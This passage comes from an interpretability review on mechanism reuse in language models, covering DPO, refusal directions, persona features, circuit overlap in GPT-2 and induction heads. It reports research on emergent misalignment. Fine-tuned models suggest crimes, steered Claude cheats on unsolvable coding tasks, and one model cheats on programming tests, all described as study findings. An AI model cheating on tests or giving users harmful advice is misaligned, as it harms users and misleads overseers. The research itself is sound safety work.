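Later work confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights, but found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of its effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, co-authored by Lee, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these activations, this change alone should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

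| Model | Original | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral, and about 3 per cent in the other two models. The rest comes from small shifts across the MLP blocks. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before, but the others contributed more, which cancelled part of the reduction.

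Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups had about as much effect as DPO, or more. That isn't surprising, because the researchers chose neurons that had become less toxic and left out those that had become more toxic. This is good evidence that the change is spread across many neurons, but weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms.

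The neurons that point away from toxicity may have been repurposed. If they formed to predict polite or neutral words and after DPO they help prevent insults, each has taken on a small new role. But they may only be making the same words more probable in more places, and the study did not test what they did before DPO.

### Refusal in base models

Chat models have a direction in the residual stream that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. To test whether safety training creates this direction, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) measured how closely the activations of chat models and their base models lined up with it. The patterns were similar, and the paper concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

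Their measurements show when the direction is active in a base model, but not what it does there. It might represent something like harm or wrongdoing, which would help the model predict how people respond to a request. If safety training then connected the direction to refusal, that would be exaptation. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes earlier findings that base models already refuse some harmful instructions, and that a refusal direction from a chat model also works in its base model. If pretraining had already connected the direction to refusal, safety training strengthened an existing mechanism.

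Base models could have learned to refuse from ordinary human conversations or from chatbot transcripts on the web. Testing a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would help separate these explanations. Some of the refusal direction may also be new, since Galichin and colleagues could rebuild only part of it from base-model features in Gemma.

### Bad advice and the toxic persona

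In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, meaning it expressed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked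 for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text. They applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

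The most powerful of the ten features was named the "toxic persona". In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about firing on mansions. In chat data, it activates on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a character who has none. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

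Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. In the main set of experiments, the increase in the toxic persona's activity was enough to separate every misaligned model from every aligned one.

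Wang and colleagues propose that the base model learned to represent many kinds of character, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the representations of bad characters more active, because they make that advice more probable. These characters also behave badly in many other ways, so the model's behaviour gets worse in general.

Two of their other experiments fit this account. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not depend on undoing that training. It also appeared when they rewarded bad answers through reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, so the model probably had most of what it needed already. Training on wrong answers written by people, however, did not activate the toxic persona much. The model then gave bad answers only when it was also becoming incoherent,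 which the researchers consider a different effect.

### Depicting a villain and behaving like one

The toxic persona is a good candidate for exaptation. It seems to have formed because it helped the base model predict what unpleasant characters say, but in an assistant it now contributes to a different activity, giving users harmful advice.

But a chat model produces the assistant's replies in much the same way as a base model produces a character's lines, by predicting what this speaker would say next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes this view of assistants in general. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, fine-tuning makes the toxic persona active for a different speaker but does not exapt it, because it represents what sort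 of character is speaking both before and after fine-tuning.

This view explains why the effect of training on insecure code depends on context. Someone who slips security holes into a program without being asked is probably malicious or careless, but someone who writes them on request may just be following instructions. As Marks and colleagues describe, models trained on the same insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the user explicitly asks for it in the training prompts.

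The timing of any change of role is also uncertain. The toxic persona feature was already active in chats where users asked the assistant to play a character without rules, and steering with it changed the behaviour of the original chat model. So if the feature took on a new role, this probably happened when OpenAI first turned the base model into an assistant, and training on bad advice later made it active in more situations.

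Researchers infer the feature's original role from the text that activates it. They could test this inference by removing the feature from the base model and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting villains' lines. If nothing gets worse, the feature may have been a spandrel. They could also steer the base model with the feature while it continues a story in which an adviser talks to a client. If the adviser's advice turns harmful, the feature could already do in the base model what it does in the assistant, which would count against exaptation.

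### Where the persona features come from

Because the OpenAI autoencoder learned its features from the base model, the toxic persona direction very likely existed before any fine-tuning. But as in the study of feature drift, such an autoencoder cannot show how much of the misalignment came from something fine-tuning added.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in pretraining text. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and rule-breaking characters, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers traced these features to a sample of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains,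 domination and characters who set out to do harm. This fits the idea that the features formed to predict fiction and similar text. But a document can match a feature without having helped to form it, and settling the question would require a model trained without such documents.

Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The assistant's behaviour therefore depends partly on the characters in its pretraining text, although this result doesn't connect that behaviour to any particular internal feature.

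A stricter test is to identify the relevant directions before any harmful training and then prevent the model from using them. Nadaf (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the sets overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

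Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from the residual stream at every step. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 per cent when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned. Removing them only after harmful fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so they seem to matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it afterwards.

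The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The protected model scored 0 for following the narrow lesson, compared with 0.902 after ordinary fine-tuning. So the model may need the removed directions to represent any bad character, and a model that can't learn the narrow lesson has nothing to generalise. The random directions probably also carried less of the model's normal activity, which would make them a weak comparison. Nadaf took the directions from a model that had already had instruction training, so the experiment shows that they existed before the harmful fine-tuning but doesn't establish that they came from pretraining. Nadaf names repeating the extraction on a base model as one of the most valuable missing measurements.

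*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct rather than selecting a bad character. To test this, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in different personas just as the base model would. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, selection alone would be enough to explain the effect.

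### The assistant and its emotions

The assistant's well-behaved character seems to have similar origins. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. Steering a chat model away from the assistant's end makes it behave as if it had forgotten that it is an AI assistant. The same axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. As before, whether training repurposed the axis depends on how its function is described. It has a new function if it now represents an AI assistant, but not if it represents a helpful professional, since that description also fits the base model.

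Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared emotion concepts before and after behavioural training in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user and the assistant, and affect the assistant's behaviour. In programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, the assistant cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers steered strongly against the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they steered strongly towards it.

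The emotion vectors' activity just before the assistant's reply correlated between the base model and the finished model at 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Training increased activity for "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced it for "playful" and "enthusiastic". Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model largely inherits its emotion concepts from pretraining, where they help to predict what people in a text will do.

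However, they used the same vectors for both models and assumed that each vector kept its meaning. A vector from the finished model could pick up related activity in the base model even if training had changed its role. They also suggest that training might have adapted these concepts from pretraining to guide the assistant's behaviour. In Gould and Vrba's terms, that would be an exaptation followed by secondary adaptation. The change in the vectors' activity is compatible with this, but it doesn't show that training adjusted the concepts because they were useful.

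Marks and colleagues add a warning that applies to all the studies of character. Some representations in finished models do not come from pretraining, and researchers may find it easier to recognise the ones that do, because they correspond to familiar things in human text. If so, interpretability research will overestimate the amount of reuse.

### What remains in the model

If behavioural training mostly redirects old mechanisms, a well-behaved model still contains much of what it would need to behave badly. For example, DPO left the toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium intact. This helps explain why researchers have repeatedly found safety training easier to undo than its effect on behaviour would suggest.

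Retraining a misaligned model can similarly remove most of its broad misalignment while leaving more of the narrow behaviour it first learned. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned it briefly on correct answers. After 35 steps, either secure code or good health advice had almost eliminated the broad misalignment. But at the end of this retraining, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

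Removing the old mechanisms altogether could impair useful abilities, because a model needs some representation of cruelty and deceit to write a convincing villain or recognise abuse. In one experiment, Nadaf blocked weight changes along directions associated with misalignment during harmful fine-tuning. This made the model less prone to misaligned answers, but its score for portraying a bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Blocking changes along random directions left that ability intact.

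Old features can also help with monitoring. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5 per cent of the data was wrong, although their tests detected no misalignment at that level. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero for misalignment on the main test. But such a monitor depends on reuse, so it could miss harmful behaviour that comes from a newly built mechanism.

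## Two tasks, one circuit: indirect objects and coloured objects in GPT-2

Researchers can also look for reuse without further training, by checking whether a trained model uses the same parts for two tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 medium, a base model with 384 attention heads. They compared the heads it uses to complete a sentence with the right name and the heads it uses to name an object's colour. About 78 per cent of the heads that were important for at least one task were important for both.

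### The two tasks

In the indirect-object task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The correct name is the one that has appeared only once. Chhabra and colleagues used this task in their experiments.

In the coloured-objects task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by the question "What color is the pencil?" A solved example with other objects comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour.

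The two tasks have little vocabulary or grammar in common, but both require the model to detect a repeated word and then copy a different word from earlier in the text. The repeated word is the name to avoid in the indirect-object task, and the object whose colour the model should copy in the coloured-objects task.

GPT-2 medium ranked the right name above the wrong one in all 1,000 test sentences. On the colour questions, it always answered with one of the three colours listed but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three.

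### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, first worked out how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. They used path patching. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

1. **Detecting the repeat.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. An earlier head has marked "went" as the word that follows "John", and the induction heads attend to that mark.
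2. **Inhibition.** At the final word, "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and this steers the next group of heads away from it.
3. **Copying.** Three mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. Because of the inhibition, they attend mostly to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested the copying step separately by calculating what each mover head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the position of the repeated name affects the mover heads more than the name itself does.

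An induction head normally copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which in this sentence would be "went". Here, the inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to tell where "John" appeared before. This may be an exaptation, but that depends on what the heads did earlier in training, which the finished circuit doesn't show.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, two of which do not fit the simple account above. Heads in one group lower the correct name's logit, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. Heads in the other are backups. When the researchers ablated all three mover heads, the backup heads began to copy the name, so the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5 per cent.

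Ablating everything outside the circuit except the MLP blocks left the difference at 87 per cent of its original value. However, a search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit is probably missing something. Removing any one MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these later blocks together made the model fail.

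The account did correctly predict a mistake. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. Adding another mention of John instead did not have this effect.

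### The circuit for colours

GPT-2 small does badly on the colour questions, so Merullo and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 medium. They first repeated the search for the indirect-object circuit and found the same kinds of heads. Unlike the smaller model, GPT-2 medium has a negative mover head that helps, by attending to the repeated name and lowering that name's score.

The colour circuit begins in the same way as the indirect-object circuit, with duplicate-token and induction heads detecting that "pencil" has appeared before. Three "content gatherer" heads then take the place of the inhibition heads. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color", and pass on which object it is about. Mover heads then copy the colour. Many of these also copy names in the indirect-object task, including the two that contribute most to the colour answer.

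To check the new step, the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to chance. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent.

The inhibition heads are active on the colour questions too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they don't selectively steer the mover heads away from the wrong colours. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first word of the prompt, which is usually a sign that a head is inactive.

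### How much overlap is a lot?

The figure of 78 per cent comes from 25 shared heads out of 32. The indirect-object circuit has four heads that the colour circuit lacks (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and the colour circuit has three of its own (the content gatherers). The calculation is therefore the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either, which is known as the Jaccard index:

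J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 0.78

The paper's appendix describes its measure only as the proportion of shared nodes, which fits this reading. Dividing the number of shared heads by the size of a single circuit would give a higher figure, 86 per cent for the indirect-object circuit and 89 per cent for the colour circuit.

Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share about two (29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1). This slightly understates the overlap expected by chance, because heads that do similar jobs tend to be in similar layers. If both circuits had to fit into the same half of the model, the expected overlap would be about four. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares heads involved in flattery and lying, also tests the overlap against random sets that take layers into account. No such correction would come close to explaining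 25 shared heads.

A high overlap would mean little if any two tasks shared this many heads. Merullo and colleagues point out that, in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a war's dates with a later year shares essentially nothing with the indirect-object circuit. They also found circuits in GPT-2 medium for the war-dates task and for naming capital cities. The table counts the attention heads they list.

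| Task | Components in circuit | Attention heads among them | Shared with indirect-object circuit | Shared with colour circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a later year | 18 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Naming a capital | 16 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Merullo and colleagues report that the circuit for the later-year task overlaps with the other two by 17 and 22 per cent. But half of that circuit is MLP blocks, which couldn't count towards the overlap because the searches for the other two circuits covered only attention heads. Among heads alone, the overlap is between a third and a half, whereas less than one shared head would be expected by chance. The shared heads are induction heads and mover heads, so GPT-2 medium seems to use these for many purposes. The circuits for names and colours still overlap much more, sharing most of their components.

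The 78 per cent overlap cannot be taken as typical of pairs of tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy. The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the most direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

The largest model may still solve both tasks in the same way. Several of the heads that GPT-2 XL uses most for names also copy words on the colour task, but other heads contribute more there. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two circuits can use different heads even if their steps are the same. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) similarly found that searches on tasks involving different relations identified different heads, but that these heads were not functionally separate.

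### Repairing the colour circuit

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the two circuits work the same way, the inhibition heads should be able to help with colours once they attend to the relevant words. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and changed nothing else in the model.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy (%) |
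|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Negative mover head | 78.1 |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5 |
| All four | 93.7 |

No previously correct answer became wrong. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to direct the heads to them. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers would probably help on many tasks.

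The change in the mover heads is more important evidence. In the indirect-object circuit, inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend, and they did the same with colours. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, while their attention to the right one stayed high or increased, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. One inhibition head also affects the output directly, but not enough to account for the improvement.

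The repair is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because two circuits can contain the same heads even if those heads interact differently. The repair was a test of a prediction about how one group of heads affects another, and it showed that the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads also works when the words are colours. It would be useful to know whether forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours has a similar effect.

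But the repair doesn't show that GPT-2 medium normally reuses its inhibition heads for colours. In the unmodified model, these heads slightly hurt performance. Because they are an existing mechanism that could help with a new task but doesn't yet, they are a good place to look for exaptation. Researchers could fine-tune the model on colour questions and check whether the inhibition heads start attending to the wrong colours. If they did, researchers could compare the model before and after the old mechanism took on a new role.

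### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that two circuits may share a component simply because the model needs it for everything. They argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', did not distinguish this possibility from a shared algorithm.

They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each example, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least half of its examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. For a task A, the specificity gap is

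gap = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits)

A gap of zero means that ablating another task's circuit does as much damage as ablating the task's own. Li and Subramani computed scores with EAP-IG, the gradient method from the arithmetic study, and with RelP, which calculates the gradients differently. They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons instead of whole components. In the table, consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

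| Units | Method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Median consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5 |

Circuits of whole components were therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. Even the gap of 5.4 came almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. In one Gemma model, sparse autoencoder features gave similar results to neurons.

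The component circuits overlapped too much to be specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, or about 0.54 if the comparison between the two closely related sets of science questions is left out. When Li and Subramani compared the circuits that the two methods found for the same task, the average was only 0.23. So the choice of method affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did.

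They also ablated only the components that two tasks did not share. This usually damaged other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. Addition was the exception, because removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

### What survives of the 2023 result

Much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found comes from MLP blocks. One of the Gemma models has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. A circuit for a single example contains about 24 components, and with EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In all the models, most of the circuits' attention heads were in the parts that the tasks did not share.

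Merullo and colleagues' circuits for names and colours contain no MLP blocks, so MLP blocks can't explain why the two circuits share 25 attention heads. Some of those heads may be general-purpose, as the results for years and capitals suggest. Two of the three heads common to all six tasks in the Llama model also seem general-purpose. For example, one attends to names in the indirect-object task and to digits in addition.

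The overlap is therefore good evidence that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for names and colours, but weaker evidence that it uses the same algorithm. The case for a shared algorithm depends more on the repair, which tested how particular heads affect one another. Li and Subramani's results don't undermine that test.

Low specificity is also expected if the model copies names and colours with the same heads, because ablating either circuit should then damage both tasks. It is a problem only if the ablation damages unrelated tasks just as badly. A direct test would ablate the 29 heads for names and the 28 for colours and measure the effect on several tasks, including some that need no copying.

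Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, ran part of such a test on Pythia-410M. They selected eight heads using artificial yes-or-no prompts made of repeated symbols, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers. Keeping the heads fixed is a better test of reuse than searching for heads again on the second task and counting how many match. But without an unrelated task for comparison, these too could be heads the model needs for almost any task.

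### Sequences and strings

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found shared parts in more closely related tasks. They studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. The three circuits have several attention heads in common. One detects neighbouring members of a sequence, another passes this information to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the latest member. An MLP block is then mainly responsible for producing the next member. The table shows how much removing each head from a task's circuit reduced performance.

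| Head removed | Numerals (%) | Number words (%) | Months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects neighbouring members | 33 | 34 | 73 |
| Passes the information on | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| Attends to the latest member | 35 | 28 | 43 |

When given months in order and numerals out of order, the detecting head linked the months to one another but not the numerals. The head therefore seems to respond to order itself, which is better evidence of a shared role than the overlap alone.

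In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found heads with similar attention patterns. Ablating the heads for any one kind of sequence also made the model fail on at least 92 per cent of the two-digit additions and subtractions they tested, compared with 20 to 33 per cent for random heads. They took this as a sign that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. Li and Subramani's objection applies here, because all the tests involved mathematics or sequences. A test on unrelated text would show whether the model had lost something specific to numbers or had stopped working more generally.

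In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they then learned a mask that kept as few internal activations as possible while preserving the model's output.

The circuits for swapping, for repeating a string and for repeating its last symbol could also copy strings well, which makes sense because copying is a large part of each operation. The Jaccard index can understate this kind of overlap. If a circuit with 10 parts lies entirely inside one with 50, the index is only 0.2. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also divided the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 in this example. They also found that merging two circuits could produce one that did things neither did alone.

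### Shared heads with different roles

A head that two tasks depend on may do different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads used for several tasks often produce different outputs for each task.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, varied the question while keeping the facts in the prompt the same. Each prompt specified which arrows were present among three points, A, B and C. The model had to say either whether one could get from A to C through B, or whether an arrow went straight from A to C. The researchers shifted the output of one head slightly and measured how later components responded. In all five models, the pattern of responses changed with the question. In one model, the effect of a certain head on a later one more than doubled.

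In another experiment, the researchers kept the written question the same but changed an early activation so that the model answered a different question about the arrows. The same heads then responded to different facts, though "reading whichever arrow the question is about" would describe their role in both cases.

Whether the mover heads in GPT-2 medium are a case of exaptation also depends on how we describe their role. If their role is to copy whichever word earlier heads have picked out, it is the same for names and colours, and neither use is an exaptation. If copying names and copying colours are different roles, one could be an exaptation of the other, but only if the heads did one first.

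### Which task came first?

Examining the finished model does not answer that question. As with the number head that serves both verbs and pronouns, the heads could have formed for either task first or for both together, and any of these histories could produce the same 25 shared heads. The repair would also work in each case, because it depends only on how the heads are connected now.

We can't tell which task the model learned first from how common each task is or how well the model does it. A difficult task can be common in the training data and still be learned late. GPT-2 medium's higher accuracy on names may just reflect inhibition heads that work for names and not for colours. For the string-editing model, there may be no answer to which operation came first, because its training data mixed all ten.

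Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The indirect-object circuit was already important for its task after 9 billion of about 4 trillion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about colours stayed near chance for most of training, then rose from 38 to 98 per cent in a final stage with specially selected data. But the model may have been able to find the right colour much earlier, and may have learned only in the final stage to answer with the letter of a choice. Li and Subramani also didn't follow individual heads from one task to the other, so even in this model we don't know whether the colour task came to use heads that had formed for the name task.

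## Induction heads and the origin of few-shot learning

Researchers can more easily tell which of a component's two roles came first if they have followed it through training. Several groups have done this with induction heads, the copying heads that also appear in the indirect-object circuit. These heads form early in pretraining, and for a few years researchers usually credited them with most of what a model learns from its prompt. Later studies attribute less of this learning to them, and also show that some heads start as induction heads and later take on another role.

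### The two steps of copying

Suppose a text begins "K 7 M 2 K" and the model has to predict the next token. If the text is repeating itself, the answer is "7", because "7" followed "K" before. Making this prediction takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. **Marking.** At "7", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a record that the token before this one was "K". It does the same at every other position, so "M" gets a record of "7", and so on.
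2. **Matching and copying.** At the final "K", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "7", attends to it and raises its logit.

The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. During the copy, they measure how much of each head's attention goes to the earlier occurrence of the token that should come next. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which runs from 0 to 1. By the strict definition, an induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

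### The case for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this circuit might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. A model learns in context when it uses information in the prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never improved much. The change in predictions also looked consistent with induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because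 "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that heads could match on the token before a position as well as the token at it, which makes a separate marking head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. They also ablated heads in small models and found that, in those without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

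Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. Instead, they showed that some heads in a 40-layer model pass the random-token test and also match more abstract patterns. When a sentence appears in English, French and then German, one head attends from the German text to the earlier words that correspond to the next German word. On lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of words before it, another head gives about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines with the same kinds of words. The researchers suggest that the circuit can match things that are only similar, and so complete analogies as well as exact repeats.

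This would be an exaptation if the circuit formed to copy exact repeats and was only later used for analogies. But the examples come from fully trained models, so they show only that the circuit has both uses. Olsson and colleagues also mention a rival explanation for the timing. Models may be learning in this window to combine heads from different layers in general, with induction heads as just one result. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small models without MLP blocks, but only medium and correlational for large ones.

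*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating a finished model also can't show that the formation of induction heads caused few-shot learning to develop. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) goes further with a tiny transformer whose behaviour depends on 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When only those three could change, the model learned its task slightly faster than when all 19 could. However, the task requires only copying, so the result may not hold for tasks that require more.

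### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers have used "in-context learning" for two different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier prediction becomes as the context grows, by comparing the loss L at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

The drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 while induction heads formed. A drop of 0.4 nats means the right token is, on average, about one and a half times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th.

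The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model performs a task correctly after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Exact copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. An induction head at the last colon would promote "Athens" and "Beijing", which followed the earlier colons.

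Olsson and colleagues knew of both measures and chose the loss because it doesn't depend on a particular selection of tasks. They expected the two measures to correlate on average. But ordinary text often repeats names, phrases and formatting, and a model that only learned to copy these would improve its token-loss difference without getting better at capitals.

### The heads that few-shot accuracy depends on

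In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues found attention heads whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The sum of these outputs is called a function vector. If researchers add the function vector for naming countries' capitals to a model's activations, the model tends to name capitals even when the prompt has no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts:

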